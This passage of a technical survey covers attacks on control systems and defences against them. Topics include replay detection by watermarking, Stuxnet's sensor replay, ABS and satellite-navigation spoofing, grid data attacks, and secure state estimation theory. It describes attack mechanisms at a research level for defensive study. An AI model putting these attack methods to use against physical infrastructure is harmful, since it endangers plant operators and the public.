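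A better test uses the controller's knowledge of what it added. If it secretly adds 1 centimetre, the predicted level rises by 1, but a replayed reading doesn't rise with it, so the next residual is on average 1 too low. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe the optimal detector, which compares the residuals with the pattern the secret signal would leave in them during a replay. They also show how to choose the signal that best detects replays for a given loss of performance. When a plant has several actuators, an optimal watermark varies all of them together in one fixed proportion.

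Much of the later work tries to reduce the performance lost to watermarking or extend the method to more kinds of plants. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) examines how to maximize the probability of detection for a limited loss of performance, including for operators who are especially averse to large losses. The best controller for these operators stays the same after the watermark is added, which makes the loss easier to calculate. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the design to nonlinear plants without changing the controller, the estimator or the alarm. In *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, Ahmed et al. (2022) tested a watermark on WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed, and had to work around several practical difficulties.

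Two alternatives leave normal performance unchanged. The first, which the survey calls a multiplicative watermark, filters each sensor's output, and the receiver undoes the filtering before using the reading. This can also show which sensor's data someone has replayed. But it can't expose a counterfeit signal that reached the sensor itself, because the filter works on what the sensor has already measured. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which rewrites the controller so that it behaves the same when there is no attack, but an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold can't push the plant as far. It doesn't try to detect the attacker. The paper demonstrates the method in a simulation of four connected tanks. The method needs a guarantee that the estimation error stays bounded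 during a stealthy attack, and the single tank above has no such guarantee if the attacker controls its only sensor.

### Why a secret signal stops replays but not every attack

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a probing signal doesn't change whether undetectable attacks exist, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal. In a linear plant, the readings are the sum of a part caused by the probe and a part caused by everything else. The probe's part appears on both sides of the definition of an undetectable attack and cancels. The intruder in the house, for example, adds 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to the live readings, which still contain the response to the controller's secret changes to the furnace. A replay fails because it discards the live readings, and the response to the probe with them. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replays are not worst-case attacks.

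Rubio-Hernán and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Mo and Sinopoli's scheme in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (2016). They distinguish *cyber adversaries*, who eavesdrop on the system but don't try to learn how the plant behaves, from *cyber-physical adversaries*, who infer a model of the plant from what they intercept. The scheme detects only cyber adversaries. They later proposed switching between several watermarks, which makes the model harder to learn.

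A watermark therefore forces the attacker to learn a model and keep calculating in real time instead of using a recording. This is a real gain against most intruders, though perhaps a small one against those with the most resources.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, contained both a replay attack and a simpler attack that people often confuse with it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed the code together with what was known about the plant. Natanz used fragile, fast-spinning centrifuges in groups of 164 called cascades. So many centrifuges broke that Iran had built a protection system, which isolated failing centrifuges with valves and released excess gas pressure through an exhaust valve at each stage.

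The earlier version, a sample of which someone submitted to an anti-virus site in 2007, attacked this protection system. It placed itself between the controller's legitimate program and the electrical signals. When the attack began, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, then played them back in a loop to the legitimate program and the control room screens. The program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Stuxnet closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so the gas that kept flowing in could not get out.

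The replay alone was not enough, because a separate small controller at each stage measured the pressure and opened the exhaust valve when it rose. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet overwrote the calibration of these pressure sensors so that the small controllers treated any pressure as normal. Stuxnet had to do the same to the sensors on the pipes leading in and out. Otherwise those sensors would have shown critical values, set off an alarm and shut the feed valves automatically.

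The plant's redundancy would have caught a cruder attack, but it failed because one infected controller could falsify the readings from all of these sensors. More sensors on that controller would have added little, whereas a pressure gauge with its own display, wired to nothing else, would have shown the rise to anyone who walked past. If the readings carried visible noise, a program comparing each 21 seconds with the previous 21 would also have exposed the attack, because real noise never repeats exactly. A watermark would have been awkward because it requires deliberately disturbing the gas, and Langner notes that even a slight rise in pressure can lower output.

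The later version, from 2009, changed the rotor speeds instead. It raised them from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it took 50 minutes to slow the rotors almost to a standstill, at 120 revolutions per minute, and bring them back up. According to Langner, this version only suspended the legitimate program and did not replay recorded values as the earlier one had, contrary to common belief. The suspended program stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory, so any display connected to the controller would have shown the last normal values. Unchanging values were good enough because the rotors normally run at a constant speed.

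Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard a whole cascade slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. The sound would have been a redundant check because it did not pass through the controller.

Accounts differ on how much harm Stuxnet did. Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli write in *Physical authentication of control systems* (2015) that it caused significant damage to the plant. Langner says that nobody outside knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems visible in the 2009 reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency could in theory have had another cause. He also argues that the attackers aimed to wear the rotors out early because sudden mass destruction would have given them away.

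### A car's brakes

Stuxnet altered readings inside a computer, whereas the attack demonstrated in *Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2013) altered the physical signal before it reached the sensor. Anti-lock brakes measure each wheel's speed and release the brake on any wheel about to lock. The sensor sits a few millimetres from a toothed metal ring that turns with the wheel, and detects the change in the magnetic field as each tooth passes.

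The team built a circuit board less than a millimetre thick that fits into this gap. It carries one coil that measures the magnetic field and others that generate their own. In a simple attack, the board adds its own field to the real one, which makes the measured speed wrong but doesn't let the attacker choose it. The advanced attack is itself a feedback loop. It treats the wheel's true signal as a disturbance to cancel and the false speed as the target to follow. On a test bench with a motor and sensors from a Mazda, the attacked sensor reported almost exactly the speed the team had chosen. A second sensor on the same ring, which they did not attack, still reported the true speed.

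They then simulated the consequences in commercial vehicle software. As a driver brakes on ice, the attack makes the right rear wheel appear to have stopped. The system treats the wheel as locked and releases its brake. The other three wheels slow down while the right rear keeps spinning, and the car slides off the road. No one has shown this on a moving car, but the bench test is good evidence that the spoofing itself works.

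Encrypting the link would not help here either. A second sensor on each wheel would reveal the attack if the attacker had not reached it too, as the test bench shows, but with only two sensors the car's computer could not tell which one was correct. This is an instance of a general limit. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) shows that no method can recover the state once half or more of the sensors are under attack. Checking readings over time could also help. A wheel should start to turn again when its brake is released, so a reading that stays at zero is suspicious, though less so on ice, where the tyre has little grip.

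Some of the same researchers later applied the idea of a secret signal to the sensor itself. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors Under Integrity Attacks* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for sensors that send out a signal and measure what comes back, as radar does. The sensor varies its signal at random, for instance by briefly going silent. During the silence it should receive nothing, so a signal suggests that an attacker hasn't yet noticed the silence and is still transmitting.

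### Satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very faint at ground level, and civilian receivers have traditionally accepted any signal in the right format, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with counterfeits. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin did this to a large yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission, and made its reported position drift slowly to one side. Each time the crew steered back towards their planned line, they took the yacht further from it, while the display showed them on course. As in the house with the biased thermostat, the loop removed the error from the display by moving the plant. Aircraft and ships near war zones have since reported false positions that were not part of any agreed test.

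A second satellite receiver is a poor check because it would pick up the same counterfeit signals as the first. Radar, a depth sounder or a visible landmark would be better, since false satellite signals don't affect them. Aircraft and larger ships often also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. These would immediately reveal a sudden jump of several kilometres. But the position calculated from them drifts over the hours, and navigation systems commonly use the satellite position to correct that drift. A spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough can avoid detection by keeping the discrepancy within the normal range of drift.

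## How many corrupted sensors an estimator can tolerate

If a wheel has two speed sensors, a car's computer can detect that they disagree but can't tell which one is wrong. With a third, it could ignore the one that disagrees with the other two, as long as at most one is wrong. Control engineers have extended this reasoning to systems whose sensors measure different things and whose state changes over time. The problem, called *secure state estimation*, is to recover the true state when up to q of the p sensors may report anything and nobody knows which ones. Fawzi and colleagues found the exact condition under which this is possible when the uncorrupted sensors have no noise.

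### The condition for correcting q attacks

Suppose two possible states of a plant differ by a vector z. Because the equations are linear, the readings they produce differ by CAᵗz at time t. We say z *shows up* in a sensor if that sensor's entry in CAᵗz is nonzero at some time. A sensor in which z never shows up gives the same readings for both states, so it cannot help tell them apart.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that an estimator can recover the state despite any attack on q sensors if and only if every nonzero z shows up in more than 2q sensors. In symbols, where "supp" means the set of sensors with a nonzero entry,

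|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAⁿ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0.

As with ordinary observability, n rounds of readings are always enough.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some z shows up in only 2q sensors or fewer. Split these sensors into two groups, L and M, with at most q in each, and compare two situations:

- The plant starts in state z. The attacker controls M and makes its sensors report zero.
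- The plant starts in state 0. The attacker controls L and makes its sensors report what they would show if the state were z.

In both situations, the sensors in L report the readings of z, those in M report zero, and all the others report zero because z doesn't affect their readings. The operator receives identical numbers from two different states, so no estimator can be right both times. Adding the same state x to both situations gives the general case, in which the operator can't tell x + z from x. If the state is x + z, the sensors in M are corrupted, and if it is x, those in L are.

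The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that two states a and b can each explain the readings with at most q corrupted sensors. Any sensor that is uncorrupted in both explanations must give the same reading for a and b, so a − b doesn't show up in that sensor. The difference can therefore show up in at most 2q sensors, which the condition rules out unless a = b. Exactly one state therefore fits the readings with q or fewer corrupted sensors, and an estimator can find it by searching.

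The factor of 2 arises because an attacker can make two states indistinguishable by corrupting only half of the sensors whose readings differ between them. There is then no way to determine from the readings which half is corrupted. A condition of similar form appears in work on AI systems that learn from rewards.

### Removing sensors instead of testing states

The condition is hard to check directly because there are infinitely many vectors z to test. Shoukry and Tabuada replaced it with an equivalent condition on sensors. A system is *k-sparse observable* if its state can still be determined after removing any k sensors. They proved that an estimator can correct q attacks if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. If some z shows up in at most 2q sensors, then after removing those sensors, the remaining measurements are the same for x and x + z. Conversely, if removing some 2q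 sensors makes the state impossible to determine, then some z shows up only in those sensors.

This version can be checked with a finite, though possibly very large, number of ordinary rank tests for observability. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned controllers in mobile-phone networks, still uses it as the criterion for recovery.

Tabuada and Shoukry also interpret the result in terms of error-correcting codes. If a system is k-sparse observable, the readings from any two different states differ in at least k + 1 sensors. Similarly, in a code that sends every bit three times, 000 and 111 differ in three places, so the receiver can correct one wrong bit by majority vote. In a control system, the plant and its sensors act as the code. Unlike a communications engineer, who can usually choose the code, a control engineer mostly has to accept the plant as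 it is.

### The ceiling of half the sensors

No z can show up in more than p sensors, so 2q must be less than p. No estimator can therefore correct attacks on half or more of the sensors, as the example of the two wheel sensors illustrated. The largest possible q is 2 for 5 sensors, 9 for 20 and 17 for 35.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this ceiling. Choosing the entries of A and C at random from a continuous range gives a system below the ceiling with probability zero. A sensor misses a difference z only if certain sums cancel exactly, which practically never happens with random entries.

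Real plants, however, are not random. A tank's level gauge measures only that tank, and the matrix H of a power grid is mostly zeros. These exact zeros can keep a plant well below the ceiling. They also make it matter a great deal exactly how the state evolves, as a small example shows.

### Five sensors and two state variables

Suppose that a plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. Sensors 1 to 4 all measure x₁, and sensor 5 measures x₂.

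If neither variable ever changes, A is the identity matrix, and the difference z = (0, 1) shows up only in sensor 5. Correcting q attacks requires it to show up in more than 2q sensors, so the estimator cannot correct even one. If the true state is (3, 1) and an attacker makes sensor 5 report 7, the readings are exactly those of an unattacked system in state (3, 7). The four sensors on x₁ cannot help here, although they would let the operator recover x₁ by majority if one of them were attacked.

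Now suppose that x₂ doubles at every step and also flows into x₁:

A = [[1, 1], [0, 2]], so that x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t).

From the state (3, 1), x₁ takes the values 3, 4, 6 and x₂ takes the values 1, 2, 4. Sensors 1 to 4 now reveal x₂ as well, because the increase in x₁ from 3 to 4 equals the starting value of x₂. If the attacker makes sensor 5 report 7, 14, 28, the operator can reject those readings, since the other four sensors all imply that x₂ started at 1.

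In this plant, the estimator can correct an attack on any one sensor. Fawzi and colleagues show that when the eigenvalues of A all have different magnitudes, it is enough to check the *eigenvectors*, the states that the plant merely multiplies by a fixed factor at each step. This plant's eigenvectors are (1, 0), which stays the same, and (1, 1), which doubles. The vector (1, 0) gives a nonzero reading in four sensors, and (1, 1) does so in all five. The smaller count, four, is more than 2q when q = 1 but not when q = 2, so the largest q is 1.

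Two attacked sensors are too many. Suppose the plant starts at (3, 1) and the attacker makes sensors 1 and 2 report 5, 6, 8, the values x₁ would take if the plant had started at (5, 1). Sensors 3 and 4 report 3, 4, 6, and sensor 5 reports 1, 2, 4, which fits both starting states. The operator can't tell from the readings whether sensors 1 and 2 were attacked and the plant started at (3, 1), or sensors 3 and 4 were attacked and it started at (5, 1).

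The plant's motion can make an even greater difference. Fawzi and colleagues describe a plant in which n sensors each measure one of n state variables, and the values rotate in a circle, with each variable taking its neighbour's value at every step. If the values stood still, losing one sensor would mean losing one variable. Because they rotate, each sensor eventually measures every value, and the system can tolerate the maximum number of corrupted sensors, which is half.

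### Changing the plant to make it more resilient

An engineer can sometimes create such mixing on purpose. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant whose local controller has secure, wired access to the state, while a supervisory centre receives the sensor readings over wireless links that an attacker might alter. The local controller's commands change how the state evolves, and therefore how many attacks the centre can correct.

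Take the same five sensors on a plant where x₁ stays constant, x₂ doubles at every step, and neither affects the other. The centre cannot correct any attack, because (0, 1) again shows up only in sensor 5. Suppose that the local controller can add the same amount u to both variables and chooses u = 0.4x₁ − 2.7x₂. The plant then follows

x₁(t+1) = 1.4x₁(t) − 2.7x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.4x₁(t) − 0.7x₂(t).

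Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.2, so the feedback also stabilises x₂, which would otherwise grow without limit. Both eigenvectors can now be observed from every sensor, and the centre can correct attacks on two sensors, the maximum for five. It can calculate the whole state from any single sensor's measurements, so the three unattacked sensors give the same state and form a majority.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that this works for any plant that a single command can fully control. The engineer can reach the ceiling with almost any eigenvalues that differ in size. The added security therefore reduces performance by practically nothing, but it requires that the attacker cannot reach the local controller's own measurements.

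### Detecting attacks and correcting them

Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove in *On Redundant Observability* that an estimator can detect any attack on up to q sensors if and only if the system is q-sparse observable, whereas correction requires 2q-sparse observability. To go unnoticed, an attacker must produce readings that match a different state, which means altering every sensor whose readings differ between the two states. If that always takes more than q sensors, an attacker who controls at most q will leave a nonzero residual.

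The same system can thus detect twice as many attacks as it can correct. In the three-meter power grid, some state changes affected only two meters, so the operator could detect one altered meter but not identify it.

Lee and colleagues define a system's *security index* as the smallest number of sensors that an undetectable attack must alter. They show that the eigenvectors alone determine this index in any linear plant, even when some eigenvalues have the same magnitude. If the index is s, an estimator can detect attacks on up to s − 1 sensors and correct attacks on up to (s − 1)/2, rounded down.

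| Plant with four sensors on x₁ and one on x₂ | Security index | Attacks it can detect | Attacks it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variable changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ doubles and flows into x₁ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Local feedback mixes both variables | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Lee and colleagues tested their estimator on a simulated machine with three rotating discs joined by springs. Three of its five sensors measure the discs' angles, and the other two measure the differences in angle between neighbouring discs. Turning all the discs by the same angle changes only the first three measurements. The security index is therefore 3, so the estimator can correct for one corrupted sensor rather than the two that five sensors might allow. Two seconds into the simulation, an attacker began to falsify the first disc's angle measurement. The estimate stayed close to the true state, and the third disc still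 followed its target.

Their method gives each sensor its own small estimator, which recovers as much of the state as that sensor's measurements allow. A detector compares these partial estimates, and the program searches for the corrupted sensors only when the detector raises an alarm. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to a class of nonlinear plants, with the same requirements for detection and correction.

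### When detection makes matters worse

An operator who detects an attack but cannot correct the data might do best to shut the plant down or consult an independent instrument. Power-grid estimators typically try to repair the data instead, by discarding suspicious readings and recalculating the state. In theory, the best strategy is to discard the fewest readings that leave the rest consistent. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath, 2015) shows how an attacker can exploit this strategy to get uncorrupted readings discarded.

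The attacker starts from an undetectable attack that would alter k sensors, but alters only just over half of them, k/2 + 1 rounded down. The unaltered sensors among the k disagree with the altered ones and set off the alarm, but because they are in the minority, the estimator discards them and accepts the false state. In the five-sensor plant where x₂ flows into x₁, suppose an attacker makes sensors 1, 2 and 3 each report 5, 6, 8. Only sensor 4, which correctly reports 3, 4, 6, disagrees with them, so the estimator discards it and settles on (5, 1). An undetectable attack would have required altering all four sensors.

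In the grids where Liu, Ning and Reiter found hidden attacks on four meters, the same calculation gives three. This agrees with the theorem, since a system with a security index of 4 can correct only one attack.

Protecting meters helps less against this attack than against hidden ones. In the five-sensor plant, securing sensor 4 would rule out every hidden attack, because the whole state can be recovered from that sensor's readings over time. But an estimator that doesn't treat the secured sensor differently will still discard it when its readings conflict with those of the other three. Deka and colleagues prove that, for grids whose meters measure line flows and voltage angles, such an attack always exists if fewer than half of the meters are protected. Protecting a basic set of meters is enough to rule out hidden attacks.

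Their estimator does not take into account which meters are protected. An operator who knows which ones are could refuse to discard their readings, which seems much cheaper than protecting half the grid.

### Why the bound and the culprits are hard to compute

For a small plant, an engineer can find the largest correctable q by removing every possible group of sensors and checking whether the rest still determine the state. In the worst case this takes 2ᵖ rank calculations, which is about a million for 20 sensors and 34 billion for 35. Identifying the corrupted sensors during an attack is a similar problem. The obvious method is to find the state that explains the measurements with the fewest corrupted sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this always gives the true state if the number of attacked sensors is within the correctable limit. The method doesn't require knowing how many sensors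 are under attack, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, prove that no algorithm can always find the smallest set of corrupted sensors quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think unlikely. Such an algorithm could also be used to quickly find the solution with the fewest nonzero entries to any system of linear equations, a problem known to be *NP-hard*. Checking sparse observability is hard as well. Naming the sensors whose removal hides part of the state proves that a system fails the check, but there is no known short proof that a system passes.

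The hard cases in their proof are plants whose state does not change, with A equal to the identity matrix. A grid estimator that treats each batch of readings as a snapshot has to solve this form of the problem. The task can be much easier when the state changes over time. Mao and colleagues split the state into one part for each eigenvalue. If at least 2q + 1 sensors can each determine a given part, at least q + 1 of them are uncorrupted and agree, so a majority vote gives its correct value.

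The five-sensor plant in which x₂ flows into x₁ allows such a vote. Any starting state can be written as a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), where the first part stays constant and the second doubles at each step. The state (3, 1), for example, has a = 2 and b = 1. Each sensor on x₁ reads a + b at first and a + 2b one step later, while sensor 5 reads b and then 2b. Suppose an attacker makes sensor 1 report 5 and then 9.

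| Sensor | Readings | Implied a | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacked) | 5, 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | cannot tell | 1 |

The majority gives a = 2 and b = 1 without a search through combinations. Mao and colleagues prove that if each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector, voting works for every system in which correction is possible.

Lee and colleagues found a way to shorten the search in other cases. If an estimator can correct q attacks, it needs to try only the states implied by groups of p − r sensors, for any r between q and 2q, and choose the state that fits the most sensors. With 20 sensors and q = 9, setting r to 18 leaves only 190 pairs to try. With 100 sensors and q = 25, even the best choice of r leaves about 2.4 × 10²³ groups.

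### Replacing the count with a sum

Most practical methods avoid the search by solving an easier problem that often has the same answer. Suppose three thermometers in a room report 20, 20 and 26 degrees. Least squares, the method in the power-grid estimator, gives the average, 22. It spreads the error over all three thermometers because squaring penalises one large gap between a reading and the estimate heavily. Minimising the sum of the gaps without squaring them gives 20, which leaves a gap of 6 on one thermometer and none on the others. An estimate of 20 also requires the fewest thermometers to be wrong.

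Mathematicians call the number of nonzero entries in a list its ℓ₀ "norm" and the sum of their absolute values its ℓ₁ norm. Replacing ℓ₀ with ℓ₁ turns a search through combinations into a *convex* problem, in which repeatedly moving downhill always leads to the best solution. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical way to handle such counting problems throughout control engineering. Fawzi and colleagues apply it to sensors over time. For each candidate state, their estimator measures the overall size of the list of each sensor's gaps over all T time steps, then adds up these sizes across sensors. It picks the state with the smallest total.

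The price is a stricter condition. For the ℓ₀ method, it matters only how many sensors z shows up in. For the ℓ₁ method, it also matters how strongly. Let Gᵢ be the list of readings that z alone would produce in sensor i. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the ℓ₁ method corrects every attack on q sensors if and only if, for every nonzero z and every set K of q sensors,

(sum of ‖Gᵢ‖ over the sensors in K) < (sum of ‖Gᵢ‖ over all other sensors).

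A single sensor with a large scale can make this condition fail. Suppose two instruments report a quantity x and a third reports 10x. If x is 2, the uncorrupted readings would be 2, 2 and 20, and the ℓ₀ method could correct one attack. An attacker who makes the third instrument report 50 defeats the ℓ₁ method. The estimate x = 2 differs from the readings by a total of 30, whereas x = 5 differs by only 3 + 3 = 6, so the method chooses 5. Dividing the third reading by 10 beforehand would solve the problem here. With many state variables, different vectors z may be concentrated in different sensors, and there may be no single choice of scales that works for all of them. In the five-sensor plant where x₂ flows into x₁, the condition holds for q = 1, so the ℓ₁ method corrects as many attacks as the ℓ₀ method.

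Shoukry and Tabuada designed an alternative for small computers that needs less computation. Their algorithm gradually reduces the gap between readings and predictions while treating only a limited number of sensors as attacked, so it needs an upper limit on the number of attacked sensors. In their simulations, it took about a tenth as much computing time as earlier ℓ₁ methods.

### How well the relaxed method works in simulations

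Fawzi and colleagues first tested the ℓ₁ method on a randomly generated system with 25 state variables and 20 sensors. For each number of attacked sensors, they ran 200 trials with random starting states, sets of attacked sensors and false readings, which were about 20 times the size of the state. The estimator found the exact state within 15 time steps in every trial with five or fewer attacked sensors. The theoretical maximum for 20 sensors is nine, so the ℓ₁ method seems to sacrifice some resilience for convenience. The estimator also needed more time steps, on average, as the number of attacked sensors grew.

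The attacks in these trials were large but random. A real adversary would look for the vector z that comes closest to violating the condition and imitate it, as in the example with the three instruments. Even against random attacks, 200 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. The trials are therefore good evidence about careless attackers but weak evidence about the worst case, where only the condition gives a guarantee.

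They also simulated the 14-bus grid, this time as a changing system. Its ten state variables are the rotor angles and frequencies of five generators. Of the 35 sensors, 14 measure the power injected at the buses, 20 measure the flows on the lines, and one measures the rotor angle of generator 1. The method recovered the state within ten steps in all 200 trials when up to four sensors were under attack, and in more than 90 per cent of trials when up to 12 were.

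The good results in these trials depend entirely on the assumption that the attacker could never touch the rotor-angle sensor. Power flows depend only on the differences between angles, so turning all five rotors by the same amount changes none of the other 34 readings. Without the rotor-angle sensor, the system is unobservable. Because this change shows up in only one sensor, the security index is 1 and the guaranteed number of correctable attacks is zero, although the ceiling for 35 sensors is 17.

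How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. An operator who accepted a false reading from that sensor would still calculate every power flow correctly, because the angle differences would be right. The theorem treats all errors in the state alike, including harmless ones.

The method can also handle attackers who control actuators. In a random system with 10 sensors and 10 actuators, the estimator could tolerate fewer attacked sensors as more actuators were attacked. In the 14-bus grid, attacks on the generators hardly changed the number of attacked sensors it could tolerate.

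### Why a clever controller cannot avoid the limit

The purpose of a control system is to steer the plant, and knowing the state is only a means to that end. A sufficiently ingenious controller might conceivably keep a plant under control despite attacks that make its state impossible to recover. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this is essentially impossible if the controller must bring the state to zero fast enough. Suppose that a controller guarantees, for any starting state and any attack on q sensors,

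‖x(t)‖ ≤ κ αᵗ ‖x(0)‖,

where κ is a constant and α is smaller than the size of every eigenvalue of A. Then an estimator can correct q attacks.

The proof again compares two starting states. If an estimator could not correct q attacks, there would be some nonzero state z and two attacks that made z and 0 produce the same readings forever. The controller would then issue the same commands in both cases. The guarantee requires a plant that starts at 0 to stay there, so these commands must have no effect on the state. A plant that started at z would therefore evolve as if it had no controller. But every eigenvalue is larger than α, so its state could not shrink as fast as the guarantee requires.

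Engineers can therefore design an attack-resistant estimator and an ordinary controller separately, with the controller treating the estimate as the true state. Tabuada and Shoukry point out that the controller can remain linear and unchanging whatever pattern the attacks follow, so only the estimator needs to be complex.

The five-sensor plant in which x₂ flows into x₁ has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Any controller that brought both variables to zero at a steady exponential rate would meet the theorem's condition, so no controller can do this against every attack on two sensors. If neither variable changes by itself, attacking one sensor is enough to defeat any such controller.

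The speed requirement is essential. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a plant whose state variables all halve at every step, with one sensor for each. No estimator can correct even one attack, because no other sensor measures the same variable. Yet the state still decays to zero under any attack if the controller does nothing, because such a controller ignores the sensors.

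## Noise, trusted sensors and attacks beyond the limit

An estimator can correct attacks on q sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. This theorem assumes that the sensors are noiseless, the actuators follow their commands, the plant is linear and the operator knows it exactly, and at most q sensors are attacked. Real systems rarely meet all of these conditions.

### Small lies inside the noise

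Suppose three thermometers measure the temperature of a room and an attacker may control one of them. Without noise, the two honest thermometers agree exactly, so any false reading from the third stands out. With noise, even honest thermometers disagree. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.77 degrees, the averages of 100 readings from two honest thermometers typically differ by 0.11 degrees, which hides a constant error of 0.1 degrees added by the attacker. After 10,000 readings, the typical difference is 0.011 degrees and the added error stands out, but the attacker can always choose one too small to detect from the readings collected so far.

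Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, therefore don't try to catch every lie. They call an attack *effective* if it raises the estimator's average squared error noticeably above what the same sensors would give without an attack, and they look only for effective attacks. Their guarantee covers a 2k-sparse observable system in which the attacker controls at most k of the p sensors. Over a long enough period, with high probability,

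average squared error ≤ P + ε,

where P is the error of the best estimator that uses only the worst group of p − k honest sensors, and ε is a margin that shrinks as the period grows.

Suppose the temperature also drifts at random, with a variance of 0.01 between readings. A Kalman filter predicts the next temperature with an error variance of 0.05 from three uncorrupted thermometers and 0.06 from two, so the attack raises the typical error only from 0.22 to 0.24 degrees. If one thermometer is much better than the others, with a noise variance of 0.06, the typical error with all three is 0.17 degrees. The attacker does best to take over that one, which raises the error to 0.24 degrees.

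No estimator can guarantee less, because the attacker can make every sensor under their control report zero. Those sensors then carry no information, and even someone who knew which ones they were would have only the other p − k to work with.

To achieve the bound, Mishra and colleagues run a Kalman filter on each group of p − k sensors. They accept a group if its squared residuals, averaged over the period, are about as large as noise alone would make them. An accepted group may still contain corrupted sensors. But if each sensor measures the whole state, as the thermometers do, it takes only one honest sensor in the group to limit the damage. That sensor's residual is e + v, where e is the estimation error and v the sensor's own noise, and its average square is

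avg(e²) + avg(v²) + 2·avg(ev).

The attacker cannot know v in advance, so e and v are unrelated and the last term tends to zero. The middle term tends to the known noise variance. Passing the test therefore requires avg(e²) to be close to or below P. In general, an accepted group contains at least p − 2k honest sensors, and 2k-sparse observability ensures these are enough to determine the state.

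The guarantee limits the average error over a long period, so the error could still be large for a short time.

### The largest error at any moment

An engineer who has to keep a vehicle away from a wall needs a bound on the largest error at any moment, not just on the average. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) provides such a bound, assuming that the disturbances never exceed a known size. The attacker may control every sensor but wants to keep the residual at or below the alarm threshold ν.

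In normal operation, the estimator's corrections continually shrink the error. An attacker who can calculate the operator's estimate can choose the readings so that the residual takes any value up to ν. The corrections then no longer depend on the true state, and the attacker can use them to push the estimate away from it. The bound has the form

peak error ≤ g₁·d + g₂·ν,

where d is the largest disturbance, and g₁ and g₂ measure how strongly the uncorrected plant amplifies disturbances and false residuals. In an example with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.5, g₁ is 9.97 and g₂ is 8.36. The threshold that rules out false alarms is 1.72. The bound is then 19.37, compared with 1.22 when nobody interferes.

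Lowering the threshold reduces the bound but causes false alarms, and in this example even a threshold near zero would leave the bound at about 5. If the plant is unstable, the attacker can make the error grow without limit. The bound is fairly tight for stable plants. In 1,000 randomly generated systems, it was never more than 1.44 times the true worst case.

Such bounds matter for *safety filters*, programs that change the controller's command only when it would take the plant out of a permitted region, and then as little as possible. A filter that works from an estimate has to leave a margin for the estimate's error. In Stafström and colleagues' simulation, an attacker steered the plant into a forbidden state without raising an alarm when the margin was 1.22. With a margin of 19.37 the plant stayed safe, but a margin this wide can rule out much of the useful operating range. *Runtime Assurance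 Under Measurement Attack* also points out that an estimate may get worse gradually while a safety guarantee that relies on it fails all at once.

Stafström and colleagues also design an estimator that limits what an attacker can do by altering the readings, but it has a larger error in normal operation. Setting the alarm threshold at three quarters of the level that rules out false alarms often led to very few false alarms.

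### What a trusted sensor buys

The results so far assume that an attacker could corrupt any sensor, but engineers may be able to put some sensors, called trusted sensors, beyond the attacker's reach. The proof of the 2q theorem compares two states whose readings an attacker can make identical, which is impossible if a trusted sensor's readings differ between the states. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so an estimator can correct q attacks on the untrusted sensors if and only if every nonzero difference z between two states changes the readings of at least one trusted sensor or of more than 2q untrusted ones.

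Take the plant in which neither of two variables changes, sensors 1 to 4 measure x₁ and sensor 5 measures x₂.

| Trusted sensors | Attacks on the other sensors that an estimator can correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | 0 |
| Sensor 5 | 1 |
| Sensors 1 and 5 | Any number |

Protecting only sensor 1 does not help with the weak point, x₂. Protecting sensor 5 removes that weakness, and the other four sensors can then correct for one corrupted sensor among them.

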